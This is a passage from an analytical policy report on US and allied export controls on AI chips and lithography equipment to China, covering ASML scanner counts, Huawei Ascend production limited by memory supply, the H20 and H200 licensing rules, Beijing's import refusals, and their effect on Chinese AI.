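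Nobody can reconstruct the 343 from ASML's accounts, but parts of it can be checked. CTS estimates that Chinese companies bought 90 NXT:1980i immersion scanners in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than $13 billion, or about $73 million each. ASML sold 129 and 131 immersion scanners worldwide in those years, so Chinese companies would have bought about 70% of them. The US House Select Committee on the CCP collected data from the toolmakers and also found that most of the immersion scanners ASML sold in 2024 went to China. The spending is plausible too, because the 89 scanners would have cost about $6.5 billion in 2025, when Chinese customers bought roughly $9.1 billion of machines from ASML.

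ASML's head in China gave TMTPost (2023) a much larger number, saying the company would have nearly 1,400 machines installed there by the end of 2023, but he was including older kinds of lithography and measuring equipment.

Most of China's immersion scanners make chips for cars, phones and memory, and AI processors need few of them. CTS estimates that one NXT:1980i could support more than 100,000 chips of the 910C class a year if the fab has all the other machines it needs, according to iXBT's *Китай накопил 343 установки ASML для выпуска 7-нм чипов* (2026). At that rate, 15 scanners would be enough for 1.5 million chips. Castellano's estimate of 20 scanners for a fab that makes 50,000 wafers a month implies that even fewer would be needed. Stopping new scanner sales would therefore not stop Ascend production, because China could reassign machines it already has.

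### How many Ascend chips Huawei can make

The number of processors that a foundry can supply in a year is

wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of that year and 60,000 in 2026. It thought Ascend chips would need at most 20,000 a month. If Huawei got all 20,000 and used them for the Ascend 950, it would have 240,000 wafers a year. With 143 dies per wafer, a 40% yield and two dies per chip, that is enough for 6.9 million chips. If a fifth of those failed during packaging, as Epoch assumes for earlier models, 5.5 million would be left, equal to about 2.8 million H100s.

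Each Huawei AI chip needs memory, and limited supply will sharply reduce how many the company can make. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, by adding up how many chips each source of memory can support.

| Source of memory | Ascend model | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
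| Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The last column follows from Epoch's total and from the 950's rating of about half an H100.

At a 40% yield, SMIC would need fewer than 7,000 wafers a month to supply all the processors in the table. If the yield fell to 20%, it would need about 13,000, still well below its capacity. Halving the yield would therefore make the chips more expensive without reducing their number. Changes in memory supply, however, directly affect output.

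| Assumption | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's middle estimate | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| Yield of 20% instead of 40% | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| Twice as much Chinese HBM | 1.7 million | 1 million |
| No foreign HBM | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Chinese HBM only, no slower memory | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Unlimited memory, yield of 40% | 5.5 million | 2.8 million |
| Unlimited memory, yield of 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |

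These results depend on SMIC having enough wafers to spare. SMIC also makes phone processors and chips for Huawei's Chinese competitors. Production takes eight months, so many of the chips finished in 2026 were started in 2025, when SMIC had less capacity. But the chips in the table would take only about 15% of even the 2025 capacity.

Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million chips matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei itself expected to ship. This gives the estimate some support, although Huawei's forecast is not a count of finished chips. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to produce up to 1.6 million dies for 2026. At two dies per chip, that is at most 800,000 chips, about half of Epoch's estimate.

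Epoch expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of that, and about a third of the 2.5 million H100-equivalents that China needs in a year to hold its share of the world's compute. The rest would have to come from other Chinese designers, imports or smuggling.

### Where the memory comes from

TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910C and found processor dies from TSMC and older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Particle News. This is strong evidence that Huawei's leading chip of 2025 depended on foreign suppliers. However, a teardown can't show how many other 910Cs had the same parts or what share of SMIC's dies work.

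Analysts estimate quantities from shipping reports, company accounts and assumptions. The Decoder cites SemiAnalysis's estimate that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million TSMC dies, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs. Epoch estimates that Chinese firms bought 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months of 2024, just before American controls took effect, and expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Epoch's estimate of smuggled memory is much weaker, and Epoch calls it speculative. It looked for unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung products, treated the excess as sales of smuggled memory and converted that revenue to gigabytes at an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte.

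China's main producer of HBM is CXMT, its largest memory maker, and a smaller company, XMC, is also starting production. Their best HBM is about two generations behind that of the Korean and American companies, and at the beginning of 2026 CXMT made too little to supply hundreds of thousands of Huawei's Ascend processors. Huawei responded by selling two versions of the same processor. The 950PR is meant for the stage in which an AI model reads a prompt, which requires a lot of calculation but less movement of data. Its slower memory, which probably comes from CXMT, can move 1.6 terabytes of data a second. The 950DT is meant for writing the answer, which requires reading the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so it gets the scarce HBM and can move 4 terabytes a second.

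Both versions count as half an H100, although the 950PR is much worse at producing answers. The 950PR makes up half of Huawei's chips for 2026, so the 880,000 figure overstates how useful those chips are.

Prices are separate evidence of the shortage. In September 2026, Chinese AI chips cost 20–50% more than two months earlier, according to a Reuters report summarised in CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026). Huawei raised the list price of a 950DT card to more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000. Epoch had assumed a price of $20,000 when it calculated that Nvidia's B300, a recent Blackwell chip, offers 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar. At the new price, the B300 offers more than six times as much. Memory had become expensive everywhere, so the price rise does not show that export controls caused the shortage. However, Chinese companies also had to buy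 advanced HBM on the grey market, where it costs more.

The shortage should ease if CXMT keeps to its expansion plans. SemiAnalysis expects the company to go from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Using those figures, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone. That would be eight times what Chinese HBM supports in 2026 but only about 1% of Nvidia's expected output, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. If Huawei also smuggled ten times as much HBM as it could buy at home, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach about 11%. These forecasts depend on CXMT's wafer plans, and a new memory factory can take longer than expected to reach a good yield.

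### The localisation rate

Chinese companies supplied less than a tenth of the chipmaking tools sold in China in 2021 and more than a quarter in 2026, according to Bernstein estimates in the Hindustan Times. Bernstein put this share, known as the localisation rate, at 16% in 2024 and 21% in 2025, as CNA's *China’s home-grown DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* reported. The 2025 figure fits the company accounts, since 21% of China's $41.4 billion market is $8.7 billion, about what the four largest Chinese toolmakers earned.

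The localisation rate can rise even if Chinese toolmakers don't sell more. If foreign companies' sales in China fell by a fifth and Chinese companies' sales stayed the same, the rate would go from 21% to 25%. This may explain part of the increase in 2026, because ASML's sales in China dropped sharply. In 2025, however, domestic supply also grew. Bernstein found that it rose by 67% in deposition equipment and 37% in dry etching, which took their localisation rates to 27% and 31%.

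Etching, deposition and wafer-polishing machines are easier to replace than other chipmaking equipment. Using sales data from TechInsights, CSET found that Chinese toolmakers' share of the world market rose between 2019 and 2024 from about 2% to 11% in dry etching, from 2% to 7% in deposition and by 8 percentage points in polishing. Their share of lithography barely changed. SMEE, the main Chinese lithography supplier, had about 4% of sales of one old type of scanner that fabs use for simple chips. CSET found Chinese gains in six types of equipment, but these did not include inspection and measurement, KLA's specialty, so that equipment also remains hard to replace.

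Progress is uneven even within the easier types. Chinese companies had over 10% of the market for one common deposition method in 2024, but less than 1% of the market for atomic layer deposition, which builds films one layer of atoms at a time and matters most for advanced chips. Sales also lag behind technical progress, and CSET's data excludes tools that a conglomerate builds only for its own use. Huawei has launched a toolmaker, SiCarrier, so the data could omit some of China's most advanced work.

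A Chinese fab could hardly work at all without foreign scanners, so a localisation rate of a quarter doesn't mean that it could do a quarter of its work without foreign machines. Chinese progress still weakens the United States' position, because American companies are strongest in etching and deposition, where Chinese alternatives are improving. The machines that China can't replace come mainly from the Netherlands and Japan.

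### Chinese scanners

In July 2026 the news site The Information reported that a state-owned company in Shanghai had started producing immersion DUV scanners. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* reported that Reuters had identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna, which had absorbed teams from SMEE and the start-up Yuliangsheng. The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for SMIC, the foundry Hua Hong and CXMT. A few days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the first five had already reached customers and were being tested in 28-nanometre production.

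Reuters' source called this mass production, which overstates an output of five scanners. The source also expected the machines to need more testing and said they were far from matching ASML's. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said a scanner must stay accurate while running day and night for a year, and that a delivered machine must still be qualified for commercial work. William Beavington of the investment bank Jefferies noted that earlier reports of Chinese progress in immersion lithography had proved false.

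Twenty machines would be less than a quarter of what China is thought to have bought from ASML in 2025. If they were as good as ASML's, they could equip one large 7-nanometre fab. But a machine that can make 28-nanometre chips with single exposures may not be accurate enough for quadruple patterning, and Aishengna has published no figures for accuracy or speed. Delays at Chinese suppliers have slowed production, and some critical parts still come from Japan, according to TrendForce (2026). The Japanese government could therefore still obstruct production by restricting exports of those parts.

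Analysts disagree widely about when China will produce immersion scanners in large numbers. The Swiss bank UBS expected it to do so within two to five years, as TrendForce (2026) reported in September. A lithography engineer who writes as @lithos_graphein (2026), in *Lithography War*, thinks even 2030 is too early. He argues that a good machine isn't enough, because Nikon still can't get its immersion scanners into advanced fabs, even though they are as good as ASML's. If he is right, the Chinese government would probably have to make fabs accept worse results for years while the domestic machines improved, which it is better placed to do than most governments.

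China is much further from making its own EUV machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had built a prototype, partly with components from older ASML systems. The government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, according to TrendForce's *Three Chinese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly Enter Global Top 20* (2026). That target implies that the machine had not yet made any. Working chips would prove only that it can print a usable pattern. A fab also needs it to print thousands of wafers a week at a good yield, and the manufacturer needs suppliers who can repeatedly make its mirrors and light source without relying on parts from old ASML machines.

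UBS judged China's lithography to be roughly where ASML's was in 2004, some 15 years before ASML started mass-producing EUV scanners. It thought a Chinese EUV machine was unlikely within ten years. China might move faster because it knows the method works, but it lacks the foreign suppliers that ASML had.

### If parts and servicing stop

If Congress banned servicing and China lost access to ASML's engineers and parts, most of China's scanners would probably keep running at first, but they would slowly lose accuracy. Production of AI processors would suffer first, because a misalignment that a 28-nanometre chip can tolerate may ruin a chip that needs several exposures per layer.

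If making AI processors takes only 15 scanners, or even 50, Chinese fabs could use the best of the country's 270 NXT:1980i machines for that work and take parts from the others. Chinese fabs already use independent engineers and grey-market parts to rebuild older ASML machines, Tom's Hardware reported. They also upgrade installed scanners to make them faster and more accurate. But old machines can supply only a limited number of spare parts, and the lasers in all the scanners eventually wear out.

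Taking scanners away from other work would also have a downside, because CXMT needs lithography machines to make more HBM. It was still importing them in 2026. Equipment imports into Anhui, CXMT's home province, reached $226 million in March, more than double the monthly average of late 2025, and lithography machines made up 57% of them. A servicing ban that also covered memory makers could therefore limit HBM supply, and with it Ascend production, even if SMIC kept enough scanners running.

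Chinese fabs have some experience of working without their suppliers' support. SMIC still makes AI chips with American etching and deposition tools that their makers are no longer allowed to service. But McGuire (2025) argued in testimony to Congress that Dutch and Japanese parts and servicing help China keep advanced tools working. Lithography scanners are also harder to maintain than etching tools, and no Chinese company has shown that it can maintain ASML's without outside help.

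ASML's departure could also help Chinese toolmakers. @lithos_graphein, who opposes the ban, warns that Aishengna could hire ASML's local engineers, take its machines apart and collect the data they produce. Triolo also thinks that pulling out the engineers would give Chinese lithography a large boost.

Japan could affect the same machines faster by stopping exports of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. A scanner can't print anything without it, and a fab uses more of it for every extra exposure. Most photoresist comes from Japan, and Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the kind that immersion scanners need, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). If Japan stopped exports, every immersion scanner in China would depend on existing stocks and whatever Chinese or smuggled supplies its owner could find.

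## The record of controls on chip sales to China, 2022 to 2026

Washington changed its limits on AI chip sales to China several times between October 2022 and January 2026. Each rule took effect on a known date, so comparing Nvidia's sales before and after it gives a rough picture of how buyers responded. The picture is rough because Chinese companies often saw the rules coming and bought early, and because Beijing was making its own rules.

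| Change in US rules | Strongest Nvidia AI chip China could then buy legally | What sales did next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022: licence required for chips with both fast processing and fast links | A800, later H800 | Continued with the new models |
| October 2023: licence required for fast processing alone | H20 | Fell, then recovered to almost $18 billion of H20s by April 2025 |
| April 2025: licence required for the H20 | Nothing comparable | Stopped, then reached only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, after Washington had reopened sales |
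| January 2026: officials consider H200 licences case by case | H200 | $2.4 billion of H200s and related products in the quarter to 25 October 2026, then a halt |

### The A800, the H800 and the H20

The October 2022 rule required a licence for any chip that reached both a limit on processing performance and a limit on the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia's A100, then its most widely used AI chip, had a link speed of 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the limit. Nvidia cut the speed to 400 and sold the slower chip in China as the A800. It later slowed the H100's links in the same way and called that version the H800.

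An H800 does as many calculations per second as an H100, so the rule did not reduce compute as measured in H100-equivalents. Slower links between chips matter when thousands of them train one model, because they must keep exchanging results, but engineers can reduce how much data the chips exchange. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, said it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in under two months.

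Epoch AI estimates that models older than the H20 make up about 180,000 of the 400,000 H100-equivalents that China has legally bought from Nvidia, and that many of those older chips arrived after the first controls.

The October 2023 rule dropped the limit on link speed and restricted chips by processing performance alone. The Commerce Department measures this by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of calculations per second, by the number of bits in each number. The H100 and H800 both score about 15,800, well above the new limit of 4,800, so selling the H800 to China now required a licence. A second limit, on performance relative to chip size, made it harder to get around the rule by combining many small chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores about 2,400.

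Before this rule, China and the other countries it affected brought in 20–25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. In the first full quarter afterwards, China's share was around 5%. Sales then recovered as the H20 became available. The H20 made up about 13% of Nvidia's AI compute revenue in the year to January 2025.

Under the 2023 rule, Chinese buyers of H20s got less than a third of the computing power that the same money would have bought in H100s. This is the clearest case in the record of a control that reduced what China received, even though revenue from chip sales to China mostly recovered within a year. The rule did less to limit the running of trained models, because the H20 has more memory than the H100 and can read from it faster.

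### The H20 halt and the missing orders

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips and parts it could no longer use. Epoch's estimates imply that Chinese customers had bought about $5 billion of H20s since the end of January. In July the government said it would grant licences after all, and in August it announced that it would take a share of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

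H20 sales came to about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift, a website that summarises earnings calls. The summary attributes the shortfall in orders to geopolitics and stronger competition in China, a market that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, valued at about $50 billion a year. Even so, Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) gives record revenue of $57 billion for the same quarter.

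Sales fell by 99% between the two quarters, and each government caused part of the fall. Washington's refusal lasted about three months, and the buyers did not come back when it ended. One explanation is that the halt convinced Beijing that it couldn't rely on American supply, which is how Farrell and Newman interpreted its reaction to the ZTE case of 2018. Another is that Beijing was holding out for a better chip. If so, it got that offer within months, when Trump agreed in December to sell the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing power.

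### The H200: a licence, a tariff and a cap

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications for chips that score below 21,000 for processing performance and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The performance ceiling is more than four times the 2023 limit, though every chip above the old limit still needs a licence.

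An exporter must certify that the sales will not delay any American customer's order or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must check every shipment but may test just a sample of the chips.

The rule also caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at 50% of what the seller has shipped to customers for use in the United States. If American customers have received a million H200s, China can receive up to 500,000. American purchases of newer chips do not raise the H200 cap, so the number of H200s that China may receive will almost stop growing as American companies move to Blackwell and its successor, Rubin.

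The United States imposed the 25% fee as an import tariff, probably because its Constitution bans taxes on exports. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the chips must be tested in the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that applications to ship them to China from any other country still face a presumption of denial. Chips for Chinese customers therefore have to pass through the United States, and a proclamation of 14 January put a 25% duty on those imports.

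Chips that stay in the country are mostly exempt from the duty. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) exempts imports that support the build-out of the American technology supply chain. The law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the measure as a tariff on chips that are not intended for use in the United States, which in practice makes it an export fee. If customs officers value the chips at their sale price, $2.4 billion of sales would raise up to $600 million for the Treasury.

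### Why 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong

Beijing did not want H200s in large numbers. On the day the new rule appeared, Roy (2026) reported in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had said China was "rejecting" the chip. Washington later approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress on 14 July that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China and Hong Kong.

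China relaxed its position slightly that month. Officials told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, according to a report by The Information cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. China might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and officials wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for running finished models. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 H200s each.

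The American licences allowed far more, up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Hong Kong was the obvious place to keep them, but it lacked enough power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

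By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, two unnamed people told Reuters. In H100-equivalents, that is more than half of the compute that Chinese companies were recorded as owning at the end of 2025, and about two-thirds of what Epoch expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter, and Financial Express points out that this covers all Hopper products, not just the H200. Dividing that sum by 600,000 gives $4,000 a chip, far below any plausible price. At $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 96,000 chips. Kessler's testimony also covered Hong Kong, so nearly all of the 600,000 must have arrived after mid-July.

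The licences would have allowed such a large shipment, since ten companies could each buy 100,000 chips, for a total of a million. Under the 50% cap, it would also have required Nvidia to ship at least 1.2 million H200s to American customers. Perhaps Nvidia or its distributors still owned most of the chips in Hong Kong and had not yet recorded a sale. The two sources could also be wrong about the number.

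On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's import limits may have caused it, but the Trump administration had also tightened its rules on overseas data centres a day earlier, and Huang, the most vocal advocate of exports to China, had been out of his job for a week. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia was setting up a board committee on national security and export controls at the same time. The halt therefore isn't clear evidence about either government's policy.

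Nvidia's forecasts do little to help judge whether sales will resume. In August, Nvidia told investors that it assumed no revenue from data-centre computing products in China for the coming quarter, but it sold $2.4 billion of them there in that quarter.

### What a refusal to buy does to leverage

In the model of Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, a supplier can demand no more than the buyer would lose if supplies stopped. The Chinese government had turned down most of the H200 chips that the United States offered, so the United States could gain little by threatening to withdraw the offer. The threat would work only if the Chinese government decided it needed the chips, or if the United States offered better ones.

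Chinese companies did want the H200. By the end of October, a server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland's unofficial market, three times the price a year earlier, according to a person quoted by CNA. Servers with Blackwell chips cost over 20 million yuan. A worldwide memory shortage probably explains part of the increase, but companies that pay such prices would presumably buy licensed chips if their government let them.

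Washington's remaining leverage therefore depends on whether these companies can persuade Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's chips. They had some success in July, when officials made an exception for training, the task Chinese chips are least able to handle. Requiring companies to ask permission also strengthens Beijing's position. If ByteDance and Alibaba decided for themselves, Nvidia could sell to whichever accepted the American conditions first, but Beijing can refuse those conditions on behalf of them all.

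Beijing's refusal to let in the chips achieves the goal of denying them to China, with no diplomatic harm to Washington. China had access to hundreds of thousands of good chips and left them in storage. But the refusal also undermines the main American argument for selling them. Kessler had defended the January policy by arguing that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, and Huang had long argued that keeping American companies out would help their Chinese competitors. If Beijing won't let the chips in, Huawei gets the customers even though Washington allows the sales.

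The refusal does Nvidia little harm. Licensed sales to China were about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. Two years before, the H20 accounted for 13% of its AI compute revenue. As long as customers elsewhere buy everything Nvidia can make, it loses little revenue from either an American ban or a Chinese boycott. That makes an American threat to stop sales more believable and weakens any Chinese threat to stop buying.

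Chinese companies also continue to buy from Nvidia. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. If Nvidia delivers them all, Chinese companies will have spent about twice as much on these cards as they did on the H20, though the orders could fall through, as H20 orders did in 2025. As with the A800 and the H20, Chinese demand moved to the best Nvidia product that both governments would allow.

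### Did the controls slow Chinese AI?

Controls could slow Chinese AI by leaving China with less compute and its developers with worse models than they would otherwise have had. The evidence that China has less compute is much stronger than the evidence that its models are worse.

Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market for AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. In 2025, Nvidia's H20 added about 60,000 H100-equivalents to China's stock, while Huawei added a little over 500,000. Nvidia's share of this recorded supply was about a tenth. Its real share was much larger because of diverted chips, most of which also arrived in 2025.

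China's share of the world's compute is falling. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned about 5.5% of the total, or 9% if the middle estimate of diverted chips is included. Huawei's expected output for 2026 and the few H200s that Beijing let in would bring China's recorded stock to about 2 million H100-equivalents. The world total should be between 43 million, counting only Nvidia's new chips, and 66 million, assuming the stock keeps growing 3.3-fold a year. China's recorded share would then be 3–5% at the end of 2026. Approving the H200s in Hong Kong would have added about one percentage point.

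The best Chinese models have stayed close to the best American ones despite the controls. By 2026 the best American model was about 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, according to a summary by Fudan University, and the lead had changed hands several times since early 2025. DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025. The same summary counts 40 leading models from the United States in 2024 and 15 from China, so the American lead was much larger in the number of leading models than in the performance of the best one.

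A gap of 2.7% is hard to interpret without knowing the scale. If it comes from a chess-style rating, in which models gain points when people prefer their answers, 2.7% of a typical score of 1,500 is about 40 points, and people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Votes on everyday questions may also miss larger differences in difficult work, such as long programming projects or cyberattacks. The easiest Chinese models to test are open-weight models, which anyone can download, but Chinese and American companies may both keep better models to themselves, so the true gap could be wider or narrower than the published one.

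Even so, the gap between American and Chinese models looks much too small if a country's models depend mainly on its total compute. American companies own at least three-quarters of the world's AI compute, about eight times China's share, counting diverted chips. At 3.3-fold growth a year, the stock takes about 21 months to grow eightfold, so Chinese models should be almost two years behind. That is hard to reconcile with the lead changing several times in little more than a year.

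Total compute is probably a poor guide to the quality of the best models because a single training run needs only a small part of it. The largest training run that Unemployment Labs traced to Blackwell chips needed the equivalent of about 7,500 H100s, less than 1% of China's recorded stock. A shortage would first limit how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve. Beijing's decision to reserve the H200 for training is consistent with this, because it protects the best models and leaves everyday use to weaker chips.

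Developers have also learned to train models with less compute. DeepSeek's work with the H800 shows that a company can achieve a lot with a restricted chip, but it doesn't show what DeepSeek would have done with more or better chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that chip bans, not a lack of money, were the company's main problem. Chinese developers can also copy methods that American researchers publish and train their models on the answers of American models. Both practices help a company stay close behind the leaders, but they would be less useful for overtaking them.

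The chips that Chinese companies rent may matter more than the chips China owns. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post based on Epoch AI's ownership data, estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents of compute. The upper figure is a ceiling, not a likely value, because it is what remains after subtracting the needs of American laboratories. But even the lower figure would raise China's share of the compute in use from 9% to about 12%.

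Stockpiles delay the effect of a control. H800s bought in 2023 were still training models in 2025, and Huawei was still using foreign memory bought in 2024. But stockpiles quickly become less important as the world's stock of chips grows, so a control that seemed to do nothing in its first year may do much more in its third.

The hardest problem is that nobody can observe what China would have bought without controls. Nvidia designs about 67% of the world's compute, and China and the other affected countries used to provide 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. A rough calculation suggests that if China had kept that share and paid normal prices, it would have had 13–17% of the world's compute from Nvidia alone at the end of 2025, compared with the 9% it probably had from all sources.

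The world's stock takes four to six months to grow by that ratio. Without the diverted chips, the delay would be nine to eleven months, so smuggling may have roughly halved it. These numbers are only illustrative, because they leave out rented compute and the Huawei chips that China would have bought anyway. Still, they suggest that most of the gap in compute would exist even without controls, because American companies spend so much more. A delay of a few months would also be hard to detect in test scores when the lead changes so often.

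The record is consistent with the controls having delayed Chinese developers modestly or hardly at all. It gives little support to the stronger claim that limiting chip sales has kept them far from the frontier, but the success of Chinese models does not prove that the controls failed.

### The AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act

Both bills were close to becoming law in early December 2026, but neither had passed. Their sponsors attached them to the annual defence bill. The House approved its version of the defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, eight days after a Senate vote to begin debate failed, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Eastland reported on 4 December that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to include the chip measures in the final text. Both chambers still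 had to pass that text, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The AI Overwatch Act would bar the president from allowing Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months. It would not immediately reduce deliveries, because the Trump administration has never allowed those sales. At its recent rate, the world's compute would grow about sixfold in 18 months, so Blackwell chips would be much less valuable when the ban ended. The act's provisions against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad could also give the Commerce Department's new rule a firmer legal basis.

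Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, had proposed the Gain AI Act the year before. That bill would have let American companies buy AI chips before China could, but Nvidia and the White House got it removed from the 2025 defence bill. The H200 rule of January 2026 nevertheless adopted a similar principle by requiring exporters to show that American customers will not have to wait.

The Chip Security Act, which deals with diversion, would direct the Commerce Department to require tracking of advanced chips sent abroad, either by location or through inventory checks. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Days before Scott gave his approval, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that can locate the chips, so that the US government can audit them. Knowing a chip's location would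 help expose smuggling but would not show who is using the chip remotely.

By Eastland's description, neither bill would ban the H200. If Nvidia decided to resume shipments and the Commerce Department kept granting licences, Beijing would still decide whether to let the chips in.

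## The record of negotiation among the supplier governments

The United States can decide alone whether Nvidia may sell a chip to China, but it needs other governments' help to keep chipmaking machines out. American, Japanese and Dutch companies made 96% of the sales of the 20 largest toolmakers in 2024, but the three governments can use that combined share as leverage only if they block the same exports at the same time. A Dutch refusal alone has been enough to keep EUV scanners out of China since 2019. For most other machines, the governments have matched each other's restrictions late or only in part.

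### What each government can legally refuse

Most allied export controls grew out of international agreements on weapons. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses, members adopt a common control list by consensus. CSIS notes that adding an item can take up to three years, that Russia is a member, and that the founding document rules out measures against any particular state. A government that wants to keep chipmaking machines out of China therefore has to act under its own law.

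The Netherlands imposed export controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023 under an article of the European Union's export regulation that lets member states control additional goods for reasons of public security. The EU cannot order its members to control chip technology. Japan imposed its controls under a 1949 foreign trade law.

| Government | Can it put chipmaking machines on its own control list? | Can it restrict sales to named companies? | Can it restrict help from its own engineers? | Can it control goods made abroad? |
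|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes, through the Entity List | Yes, for advanced chip production in China | Yes, through the foreign direct product rule |
| Netherlands | Yes | Only through sanctions | Only for weapons of mass destruction | No |
| Japan | Yes | Only for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Only for weapons of mass destruction | No |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes, with narrower powers than the US | Partly, through a law on industrial secrets | No |
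| Taiwan | Yes | Yes, with narrower powers than the US | Partly, through rules on work for China's chip industry | No |

When CSIS made this comparison in early 2025, no ally had publicly restricted sales to Chinese AI or chip companies by name. Taiwan did in June 2025, when it added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers.

The Dutch government could limit servicing of ASML's scanners by requiring a licence for replacement lasers, because it can add goods to its export control list. It would probably need a new legal power to stop an ASML engineer from calibrating a scanner in Shanghai.

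If a government's export controls don't cover foreign-made goods, companies can avoid them by moving production abroad, as a dispute between two allies shows. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for exports to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride and other chemicals that chipmakers use. Some Japanese companies responded by moving production to their South Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites. The dispute also shows that members of the supposed coalition have used export controls against each other.

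The allies have restricted exports less than the United States partly because of weak laws, but CSIS concludes that willingness and enforcement also matter. The Dutch and Japanese governments already had the legal powers they needed for their 2023 restrictions.

### From EUV to immersion DUV

In 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV scanner to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill* gives more detail, but it is a weaker source because Amuse on X is a partisan opinion newsletter. By that account, the scanner contained too little American content for Washington to require a licence. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo took the matter to the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence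 assessment, and the export licence lapsed.

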